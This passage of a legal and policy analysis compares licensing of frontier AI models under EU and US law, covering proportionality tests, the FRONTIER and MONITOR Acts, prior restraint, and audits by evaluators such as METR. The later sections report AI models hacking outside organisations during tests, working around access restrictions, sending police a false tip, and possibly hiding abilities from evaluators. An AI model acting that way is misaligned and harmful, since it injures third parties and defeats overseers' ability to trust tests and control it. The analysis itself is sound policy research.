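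The Court also checked whether the rule respected the essence of the freedom, the core of a right that no public interest can justify taking away. A law that destroys the essence fails without any weighing of competing interests. Sky lost on this point because it could still run its business and sell its rights. The Court has seldom found such a violation, but it did in *Schrems* in 2015, where a law gave public authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications.

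Most frontier developers would have no stronger argument than Sky, because they could still sell their existing models and train smaller ones. A company that only trained frontier models and could never get a licence would have a better argument. But drug companies also need official approval for each product, and this is not generally thought to destroy their freedom to do business. The essence of that freedom would become a serious issue only if the criteria were impossible to meet, which would turn the licence into a permanent ban.

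Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Developers own chips, data centres, code and weights, and a licence would restrict what they may do with them. Restricting the use of property is much easier to justify than taking it away, which requires fair compensation. In *Hauer* (1979), the Court upheld a temporary ban on planting new vines, even though it stopped a German landowner from using her land as a vineyard.

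The right to property in Article 17 does not cover expected profits. In the Sky case, the Court held that it protects established legal positions with a financial value, but not commercial opportunities. Sky had signed its contract after the EU adopted the rule on short extracts, so it could not claim a right to exclude them. A developer that began building a data centre after the EU adopted a licensing law would have the same problem. A developer that had to withdraw a model already on sale would have a stronger claim, though the legislature could weaken that claim by giving existing models a transition period.

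### Expression and research

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to express opinions and to receive and pass on information. Users' rights probably matter more here than developers' rights, since hundreds of millions of people use models to write and find things out. A release licence would interfere with users' rights, but fairly indirectly, because it would delay their access to a better tool while leaving them free to say whatever they liked with the old one.

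A licence would burden freedom of expression more directly when somebody publishes a model's weights, because an open release is much closer to publishing a document than selling access is. European human rights law allows officials to check a publication in advance, but requires very careful scrutiny of those checks because a delay can destroy the value of news. The Charter must give at least as much protection. Weights also lose value when they are delayed, since a model released six months late may interest hardly anyone.

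The Court of Justice accepted a form of advance checking in 2022, when Poland challenged an EU copyright rule that in practice made large platforms filter user uploads. The Court agreed that filters restrict expression, but upheld the rule because the law had safeguards, and in particular ruled out filters that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material. By analogy, a licensing office that held back 19 safe models for each dangerous one would need a good justification for doing so, or at least would need to decide quickly.

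Separately, the conditions of a licence could amount to censorship. A rule that models must not criticize the government would do so, even if regulators called it a safety condition. By contrast, it is easy to defend a rule that models must not help people make biological weapons.

Under Article 13, scientific research must be free of constraint, and the state must respect academic freedom. The leading case is *Commission v Hungary* (2020). A 2017 amendment to Hungarian law allowed universities from outside the European Economic Area to operate only if Hungary had an agreement with their home country and they also taught in that country. The Central European University, which was chartered in New York but did not teach in the United States, could not comply and moved most of its teaching to Vienna. The Court held that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individual scholars,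 because researchers need an independent organization to work in. Hungary said the law protected public order and the quality of teaching, but it had not shown a genuine threat to either, so the Court did not have to compare the law with milder measures.

The EU could make a much stronger case that frontier models are dangerous than Hungary could make about a university. The judgment would still help developers. It treats a rule about organizations as an interference with research, so a training licence would probably count as one even though it would not dictate what scientists study. It also gives judges reason to doubt conditions that an applicant cannot meet by its own efforts, such as the agreement between two governments that Hungary required of the university. A licence that required an AI laboratory to solve a scientific problem no one has solved would raise the same doubt.

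It is less clear whether companies hold this right. The text does not limit scientific research to particular kinds of researchers, so a commercial laboratory has a plausible claim. A court might still protect a university more strongly than a company that keeps its results secret.

A licence could avoid much of this conflict by exempting scientific work, as the AI Act does. Pistillo suggests defining such work with a distinction from EU chemicals law, which regulates scientific research more lightly than research aimed at making a product. The law identifies scientific research partly by scale (less than a tonne of a substance a year) and partly by controlled conditions. The AI equivalents would include small models given deliberate flaws to study how such flaws arise, and models designed so that people can understand their inner workings. Research on making chips run training faster would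 count as product development. Pistillo admits that the boundary is blurry, because basic research often ends up in products and some pure science, such as particle physics, is done on a huge scale. Scale may matter more than purpose for a licence, though, because a huge model built out of scientific curiosity could be just as hard to control as one built as a product.

EU judges give the legislature less room when an interference is serious and the right is important. They would therefore probably examine a ban on publishing weights, or on university research, more closely than lost sales. The companies with the most money at stake would then have the weakest claims, so a university laboratory that wanted to publish its weights would be a much better claimant than OpenAI.

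### When later inspection comes too late

EU law has a special version of the necessity stage for rules that require permission in advance. Under Article 9 of the Services Directive of 2006, a member state may require authorization for a service only if the scheme does not discriminate, has a good public interest reason, and pursues an aim that no less restrictive measure could achieve. The directive's main example of a scheme that meets the last condition is one where a later inspection would come too late to be genuinely effective.

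The directive is addressed to member states, so it would not bind an EU licensing law and is useful mainly as a model for one. The Court had already developed the directive's ideas from the treaties. The directive could apply to a national licence for selling AI services, but a country would struggle to introduce one because the AI Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems.

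*Analir* (2001) concerned a Spanish rule requiring ferry companies to get authorization to serve the islands. The Court required Spain to show that declarations after the fact could not achieve the same result, and to use objective criteria that companies knew in advance. *Canal Satélite* (2002) concerned Spain's registration and approval system for digital television decoders. The Court repeated that prior approval is necessary only if later checks would come too late. It added that approval is unnecessary if it essentially repeats checks the authorities have already made, and that the procedure must not be so slow or expensive that it deters companies.

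An AI licence would thus have to use the evaluations that developers already carry out under Article 55 rather than order them to repeat the same tests. It would also need clear criteria, because a rule that a model must be "acceptably safe" gives officials nearly unlimited discretion. The rule could name the required tests, the scores that call for extra safeguards, the security standard and a deadline for the decision. Clear criteria are easier to write for security than for control of a superhuman model, where nobody is sure which tests would be enough.

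Whether later inspection is too late depends on timing. Let t_d be the time that officials need to notice a danger, t_a the time they need to act, and t_h the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Later inspection can prevent the harm only if

t_d + t_a < t_h.

For an open release, t_h is very short. Anyone can download the weights within hours, and ordering the developer to recall the model would not remove those copies. This is the strongest argument for prior approval, but it also suggests a much narrower law. The EU could require a licence only for publishing the weights of dangerous models and inspect hosted models later. Officials have more time with hosted models because the company running them can switch them off, although that would not take back a weapon recipe a customer had already obtained.

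Theft is just as irreversible, but a release licence does little about it. A thief can steal the weights as soon as training produces them, perhaps months before the developer applies for the licence. Only a check before or during training would come early enough, but it need not be a licence. The Commission will often know about a large training run in advance, and Article 55 already requires adequate cybersecurity, so inspectors could visit the data centre while the model was still too weak to be worth stealing. The research exemption may currently prevent such inspections, but narrowing it would be a milder reform than a licence.

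The summer's hacking incidents are examples of harm during internal use or testing. The AI Office sent its formal requests months later, and by early December had not opened proceedings. That is far too slow to prevent an attack that an agent can finish in hours or days. The delay does not seem to have been disastrous, since the affected organizations survived. A similar delay would matter far more if a model copied itself somewhere that nobody could find.

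But the incidents are weaker evidence for a licence than they seem. A release licence would have changed nothing, because the harm happened before release. A training licence would have helped only if it had set conditions for how the companies contained the models they tested. A containment standard enforced by surprise inspections might have done the same while interfering less with rights. A government that wanted a training licence would have to explain why companies should also need permission to train. Its best answer is probably that some future models will be too dangerous to exist in a badly secured data centre even for a day.

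### Which tests a licence could require

Each test required for a licence is a separate burden and has to be proportionate. The paper by Mougan and colleagues, published in *Science* in February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to explain what that means. It grew out of workshops that the AI Office organized, and nine of its 22 authors listed the office as their affiliation, though they wrote in a personal capacity. It is therefore a good guide to how the enforcers may think, but some of its authors would like to be free to ask for more tests.

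The paper measures a test's effectiveness by how much it reveals about a particular risk. To be suitable, a test needs a minimum of this informational value, which the paper breaks down into four criteria:

- Realistic: the test resembles real conditions, including incomplete information and human involvement.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it must be neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
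- Specific: it measures abilities that matter for the risk, such as a step in an actual cyberattack.
- Rigorous: it gives valid and reliable results.

None of these is a yes-or-no matter, so officials would have to decide case by case how much of each is enough.

A test's burden consists of its intrusiveness and the cost of developing and running it. A test is intrusive when, for example, testers need access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupt its normal service. The tests that pass the necessity stage form a line called the Pareto frontier on the paper's graph of burden against effectiveness.

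The three cybersecurity testing methods that the paper compares each have a place on this line, for different reasons.

| Method | What it adds | Burden | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | A simple first check, with planted flaws and strong hints about where to look | Low | Failure is reassuring, success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to an expert's, and tasks from more stages of an attack | Several systems to set up, higher running costs | Shows where in an attack a model fails |
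| CyberGym | More flaws, of more kinds, in realistic attacks from start to finish | Apparently the highest | Gives more statistical certainty |

This comparison of three designs is useful, but it rests on judgment rather than measurement. The paper gives no figures for what each method costs or how many dangerous models it would catch, so nobody could draw the frontier from it. The methods also leave out some kinds of cyberattack, such as attacks on cryptography.

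A deeper difficulty is that informational value has several dimensions. Suppose one test is more realistic, and another is more sensitive but costs twice as much. Neither is better in every respect, so both pass the necessity stage, and the AI Office will have to drop fewer tests as it adds criteria. The paper partly deals with this by letting officials treat two tests as equally effective when the difference is negligible. That is sensible, but it makes the necessity stage depend on a value judgment about which differences matter.

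At the balancing stage, officials would consider how risky the model seems, how confident they are in that estimate, and how large the developer is. They could also give less weight to constraints that a developer brought on itself. For example, a company that announced a release date before it finished testing could not complain that the tests were rushed.

Starting with the cheap tests, as the paper suggests, is not always cheaper overall. Let s be the cost of the cheap test, f the cost of the full one, and q the share of models that need both because the first result was worrying or unclear. This approach saves money on average if

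s + q × f < f, or q < 1 − s/f.

If the full test costs ten times as much as the first-stage test, the two-stage approach saves money as long as fewer than 90% of models go on to the second stage. It would save the most on weaker models. Frontier models are the most likely to succeed at the easy tasks, so nearly all of them might need the full test, and the first stage would only add to the cost. A licensing office should probably skip the first stage for frontier models. The approach also assumes that a model that fails an easy test cannot do the task, which would be false for a model that hid its abilities.

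The paper counts burdens on the developer and its users, but not on outsiders. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show why burdens on outsiders matter. Hugging Face, for example, was neither the developer nor a customer testing the model. A more realistic cyber test is more informative, but it may also give a capable agent more tools and more ways to escape. Risks to third parties should therefore count as a burden of the test, and a slightly less realistic test in a sealed environment may be the proportionate choice. A licence that required more cyber tests without specifying where developers must run them could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

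## Government approval of AI models in the United States

Like the EU, the United States has no law that requires a licence to release a frontier model. In summer 2026, however, OpenAI withheld its GPT-5.6 models from the general public until the Trump administration cleared them. The administration calls its reviews voluntary, so courts have no refusal to examine. Several bills in Congress would give officials a similar power by law. The bills differ mainly in how much officials would have to show before stopping a release, and American judges would probably let Congress choose fairly freely among them.

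### The release of GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before their release. The order stated that the relevant section did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both.

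*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), an article from a progressive think tank, reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had asked it to do this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

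A wait of about 12 days is a fairly small burden and might well have been proportionate. But the administration had no public rules on what officials would test or what result would lead them to withhold approval. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the framework was almost ready, although it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

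The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, although none did so alone. The order left OpenAI free to refuse, but OpenAI had just seen what the government did to Anthropic. This argument is persuasive, though it rests on an inference about motives. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company agreed out of fear or because it thought its model needed more testing.

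The think tank accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to secret decisions that nobody can review. Officials could hypothetically name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. Even without such abuse, secrecy prevents outsiders from applying a necessity test to the decisions. For example, OpenAI might have been able to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June with its hacking abilities restricted. Outsiders cannot judge whether this would have been enough without knowing what risk worried officials and how much risk they would accept.

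The government has since asked for more. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump on 29 September. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

### What a statute would add

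A statute would help even if officials kept making the same decisions. With published criteria, a developer would know before spending money on training what its model had to achieve. A deadline would stop officials from refusing approval by never answering, as European governments did with GM crops. If officials had to give written reasons, judges and Congress could check them, and a right of appeal would allow bad decisions to be overruled.

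Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a licensing system would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political importance. They also advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since an agency must follow a fair procedure to take an entitlement away. Their main worry about licensing is that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

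The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, tries to provide both speed and safeguards. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model:

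1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to fix the problem.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons.
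4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

This is far better than an unpublished framework, but it limits judicial review. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get an ordinary judicial review of it. A 12-day hold like the one on GPT-5.6 would fit within the term of a provisional order. The Secretary could not just repeat the order, however, because a second provisional order on the same activity requires materially different facts.

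The bill would also bar anyone in the federal government, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except as the bill provides. A developer could sue if somebody tried. This would cover export controls like those on Mythos if imminent catastrophic risk was the real reason for them. Officials might give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign governments, and the developer would then have to prove the real one. The clause would also do little for a company that preferred to comply rather than sue.

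### What officials would have to show

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the act's licensing system would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Independent organizations would do the testing.

Anthropic's own draft bill would give the government much less power. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

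| Bill | What officials must show to block a release | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, since a release needs approval | The developer waits |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the Secretary's judgment | The release goes ahead unless the Secretary can support a preliminary determination |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court's satisfaction | The release goes ahead |

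Two bills use the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", but they may not be equally demanding, because the July FRONTIER Act defines it broadly. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe could be years away. A developer would reply that this makes the word "imminent" almost pointless, and a court might agree.

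Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model would help criminals cause $2 billion of damage. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could presumably withhold approval until the developer had reduced that chance. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could call that risk material, and a court would uphold the order if the reasoning was sensible. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to convince a judge, who might not consider a 10% chance enough. Going to court first also takes time, which matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

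The July FRONTIER Act has a second standard that resembles the balancing stage. The largest developers must hire an independent organization to assess whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model that fails this assessment can stay on the market unless its risk is also imminent. If it is, the organization has 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary. On the broad reading of "imminent", few models would fail the assessment without also posing an imminent risk. On the narrow reading, a model could fail and remain on sale while the developer worked on corrections.

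The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary to show that an order is necessary before issuing it. The Secretary must describe any correction that would remove the imminent risk, but may issue the order even if one is available. By contrast, a military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk only after finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, an order must be necessary to stay in force. The Secretary must lift any part of an order whose removal would not create an imminent catastrophic risk, and must answer a developer's request to do so within 14 days. A developer with good safeguards could therefore make this request as soon as it received the order. Orders can also be narrow from the start, for instance by restricting particular users or requiring particular safeguards.

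An order would normally extend to any later model trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which partly closes the distillation gap. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so an unconnected start-up could probably still release a copy.

Trahan published a revised version on 19 November without Obernolte's formal support. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors, as a category of catastrophic risk. If the emergency power otherwise works as it did in July, the Secretary could act against a model that was safe for customers but dangerous when used for AI research. Unlike the SAFE AI Act draft, the revision still has no binding federal safety standards.

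The two versions also treat the states differently. The July bill would have stopped them from imposing new duties on developers, such as safety audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 as a target. The revised bill sets a minimum that states may exceed. A report commissioned by California's governor has already proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns. A developer that satisfied the Commerce Department could then still have to satisfy California, which might act on weaker evidence of danger.

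None of this is law yet. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats then won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so the next Congress may be more receptive.

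### When American courts ask about milder measures

The Constitution would give little protection to a developer that lost sales because of one of these laws. American courts review most business regulation under the rational-basis test, which requires only a conceivable link between the law and a legitimate aim. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription. The Court accepted that the rule might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but left it to the legislature to weigh the advantages and disadvantages. A law can therefore pass this test even if it would fail the necessity stage of Germany's proportionality test. The legislature may rely on reasonable speculation, while EU judges require at least some scientific support for a suspected risk.

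Courts require more of agencies than of legislatures. In *State Farm* (1983), a regulator had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that drivers could detach the belts. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same standard for final orders. A judge would therefore probably check whether the Secretary had considered obvious milder options, much as EU judges did with the bee-harming pesticides, but not whether the Secretary had chosen the mildest one.

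Judges look harder at laws that restrict speech, and the level of review determines how much a milder measure matters.

| Level of review | Typical rule | Effect of a milder alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | Almost none |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A rule that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | Matters only if the rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary |
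| Strict scrutiny | A rule aimed at what people say | Defeats the rule if it would work as well |
| Classic prior restraint | An order not to publish something | The order is presumed unlawful in any case, and the government must prove an extreme danger |

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much room intermediate scrutiny leaves the government. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or have the app barred from distribution in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. TikTok proposed milder measures, including disclosure rules, limits on sharing data and a detailed security agreement. The government had rejected the agreement partly because it doubted that it could monitor compliance. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech, but unanimously upheld it as a way to keep Americans' data from China. It held that the government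 has latitude in designing such a law, which can stand even if a milder alternative would serve its aim adequately. The Court also rejected the objection that other apps collected similar data, so an exemption that might invalidate a law at the EU's Court of Justice can be acceptable to an American court.

The level of review can decide a case by itself. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and kept a federal law against online pornography from taking effect, largely because parents could install filters instead. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the challengers also proposed filters as an alternative to a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Six of the nine justices saw the burden on adults as incidental to keeping children out, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Justice Kagan, writing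 for the three dissenters, would have asked whether Texas could protect children equally well while burdening adults less.

A licence based on a model's ability to hack would probably face intermediate scrutiny at most. The government could argue that it was controlling a dangerous tool and that any effect on what users read or write was incidental. The *TikTok* ruling would then make it hard to defeat the licence by proposing audits instead, particularly if officials had reason to doubt they could check the results. A rule about which facts on viruses a model may explain is harder to classify, because it depends on what the model tells people. If strict scrutiny applied, the government would easily show a compelling interest in preventing an epidemic, and the dispute would be about whether filters or checks on users would work as well.

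Secret political conditions on approval would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and worries that officials could demand changes to the opinions a model expresses in return for approval. A court applying strict scrutiny would almost certainly strike down such a demand, but only if somebody found out about it and sued.

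### Approval as a restraint on speech

If releasing a model counts as speech, any approval requirement raises a further problem, because it stops the speech before anyone has shown that it is unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed advance review only with strict safeguards. The censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short fixed period, and had to prove that the film was unprotected. Of the three bills compared above, Anthropic's draft seems to fit these safeguards best, although safety advocates consider it too weak. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at the hearing, but its delay before judicial review would be a problem under *Freedman*. Courts apply less strict rules to licences that do not depend on content, so the delay might still be lawful for a review limited to dangerous capabilities.

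Calling a restriction voluntary does not necessarily avoid these rules. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court treated its notices as a prior restraint. OpenAI could have made a similar argument about GPT-5.6.

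The closest precedent on software is *Bernstein*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. A district court accepted that his source code was speech. In 1999, a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or adequate judicial review. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding, but its objections apply fairly well to the unpublished framework of 2026.

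The panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher similarly think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Even if a court decided that weights were protected, they expect it to allow the government to require a licence to release models, as an "administrative prior restraint", because a licensing procedure can give developers enough protection.

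### Why secrecy rules for research are more exposed

Mark and Scher also examine a law that would let the government classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They consider this much harder to defend than a licence because it would forbid people to publish their findings, which is a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect full protection for academic research and perhaps somewhat less for commercial research.

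Their conclusion seems right, partly because a paper is more obviously speech than a file of weights is. A paper on a better training method also harms nobody until someone uses it to train a dangerous model, which may take months and a large data centre. The threat is therefore hardly immediate, and the government can intervene later by limiting the training run. That argument fails if a discovery would let thousands of people build dangerous models on hardware they already own, because officials could not stop them later. A secrecy law limited to such discoveries would have a much better chance of being upheld than one covering all research on AI capabilities.

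Ideas are also hard to contain. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. AI research would be at least as hard to contain, since many of the people who could make the same discovery work in other countries.

Secrecy can still work for a while. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. This is decent evidence that withholding a single result can matter. But the physicists acted voluntarily, which suggests a milder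 alternative to a secrecy law. AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a law would mainly restrict universities and employees who wanted to publish.

The difference also matters for a pause. Congress could ban training runs above a certain size without banning descriptions of how to do them, and courts would be much more likely to see this as a limit on conduct. The international halt that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict both training and publication. In an American court, its ban on large training runs would be fairly safe, but a ban on publishing results would have to meet the test for classic prior restraints.

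## Whether audits and evaluations could replace a pause

A developer that challenged a pause in court would almost certainly propose audits as the milder alternative. Audits would burden nearly everyone less, so the pause would fail the necessity stage if audits protected people equally well. They could do so only if auditors noticed when a model was dangerous and somebody then acted on the finding.

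Let d be the share of the danger that auditors notice, and a the share of what they notice that the company or the government deals with in time. Audits then remove a share of the total risk equal to

d × a.

Audits reduce risk only if auditors notice dangers and companies fix them, so even an excellent test does little to reduce risk if companies may ignore the result. If auditors notice 95% of the danger and companies fix 95% of that, audits remove about 90% of the risk. If auditors notice 60% and companies fix half of that, audits remove only 30%.

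### What the tests miss

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but it also listed ways this could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they get larger.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so well that the results no longer reveal much. Anthropic also disclosed that a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. Tests of the model alone could not have found that gap, so auditors have to check the systems around a model too.

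Without good tests, a company has to rely on softer evidence. For its February risk report, Anthropic used a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It thought the survey was too small and badly framed to show much about the overall risk. Outside reviewers are useful for finding weak arguments like this one, but that does not establish how dangerous the models are.

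Testing can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a form it should not have, or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic said these cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July.

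Those earlier incidents happened because Anthropic mistakenly told its models during tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, when they were online. An outside partner had built all of these tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has since restricted internet access during testing. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, so they may reveal less about how a model would behave in ordinary use.

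### What outsiders can see

METR's access to Anthropic improved a lot during 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six researchers would have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and promised to redact only narrow categories, such as customers' data and details of model architectures.

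METR used deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

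Outsiders cannot check this conclusion properly. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

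Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities research. A government would need the same information to enforce a pause that exempted safety research.

Anthropic has a respectable reason for the redactions, because publishing the evidence might intensify the race. But a court could read the evidence in private, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it. Heavy redaction can also be avoided. METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report identifies.

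The best evidence for deep access comes from METR's second review of the August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could hardly have discovered this, and they learned of it only in November.

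### Who hires the auditor

METR took no payment for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic cannot take away. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. The point about authority seems stronger than the point about social ties, because METR published an awkward finding despite its ties but could not make Anthropic go ahead with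 the compute check.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. A commercial audit firm could struggle to meet these criteria if a few AI companies provided most of its income. A government could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would cost the developers little more than hiring auditors themselves.

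However, officials also face pressure. Staff at the US Commerce Department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that office wanted a model released quickly, the testers might find it hard to object.

### Whether a finding stops anything

The White House task force has set dates for the safety accord that six companies signed in September. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each due to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines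 also do not require a company to delay a release if its auditor finds a serious problem.

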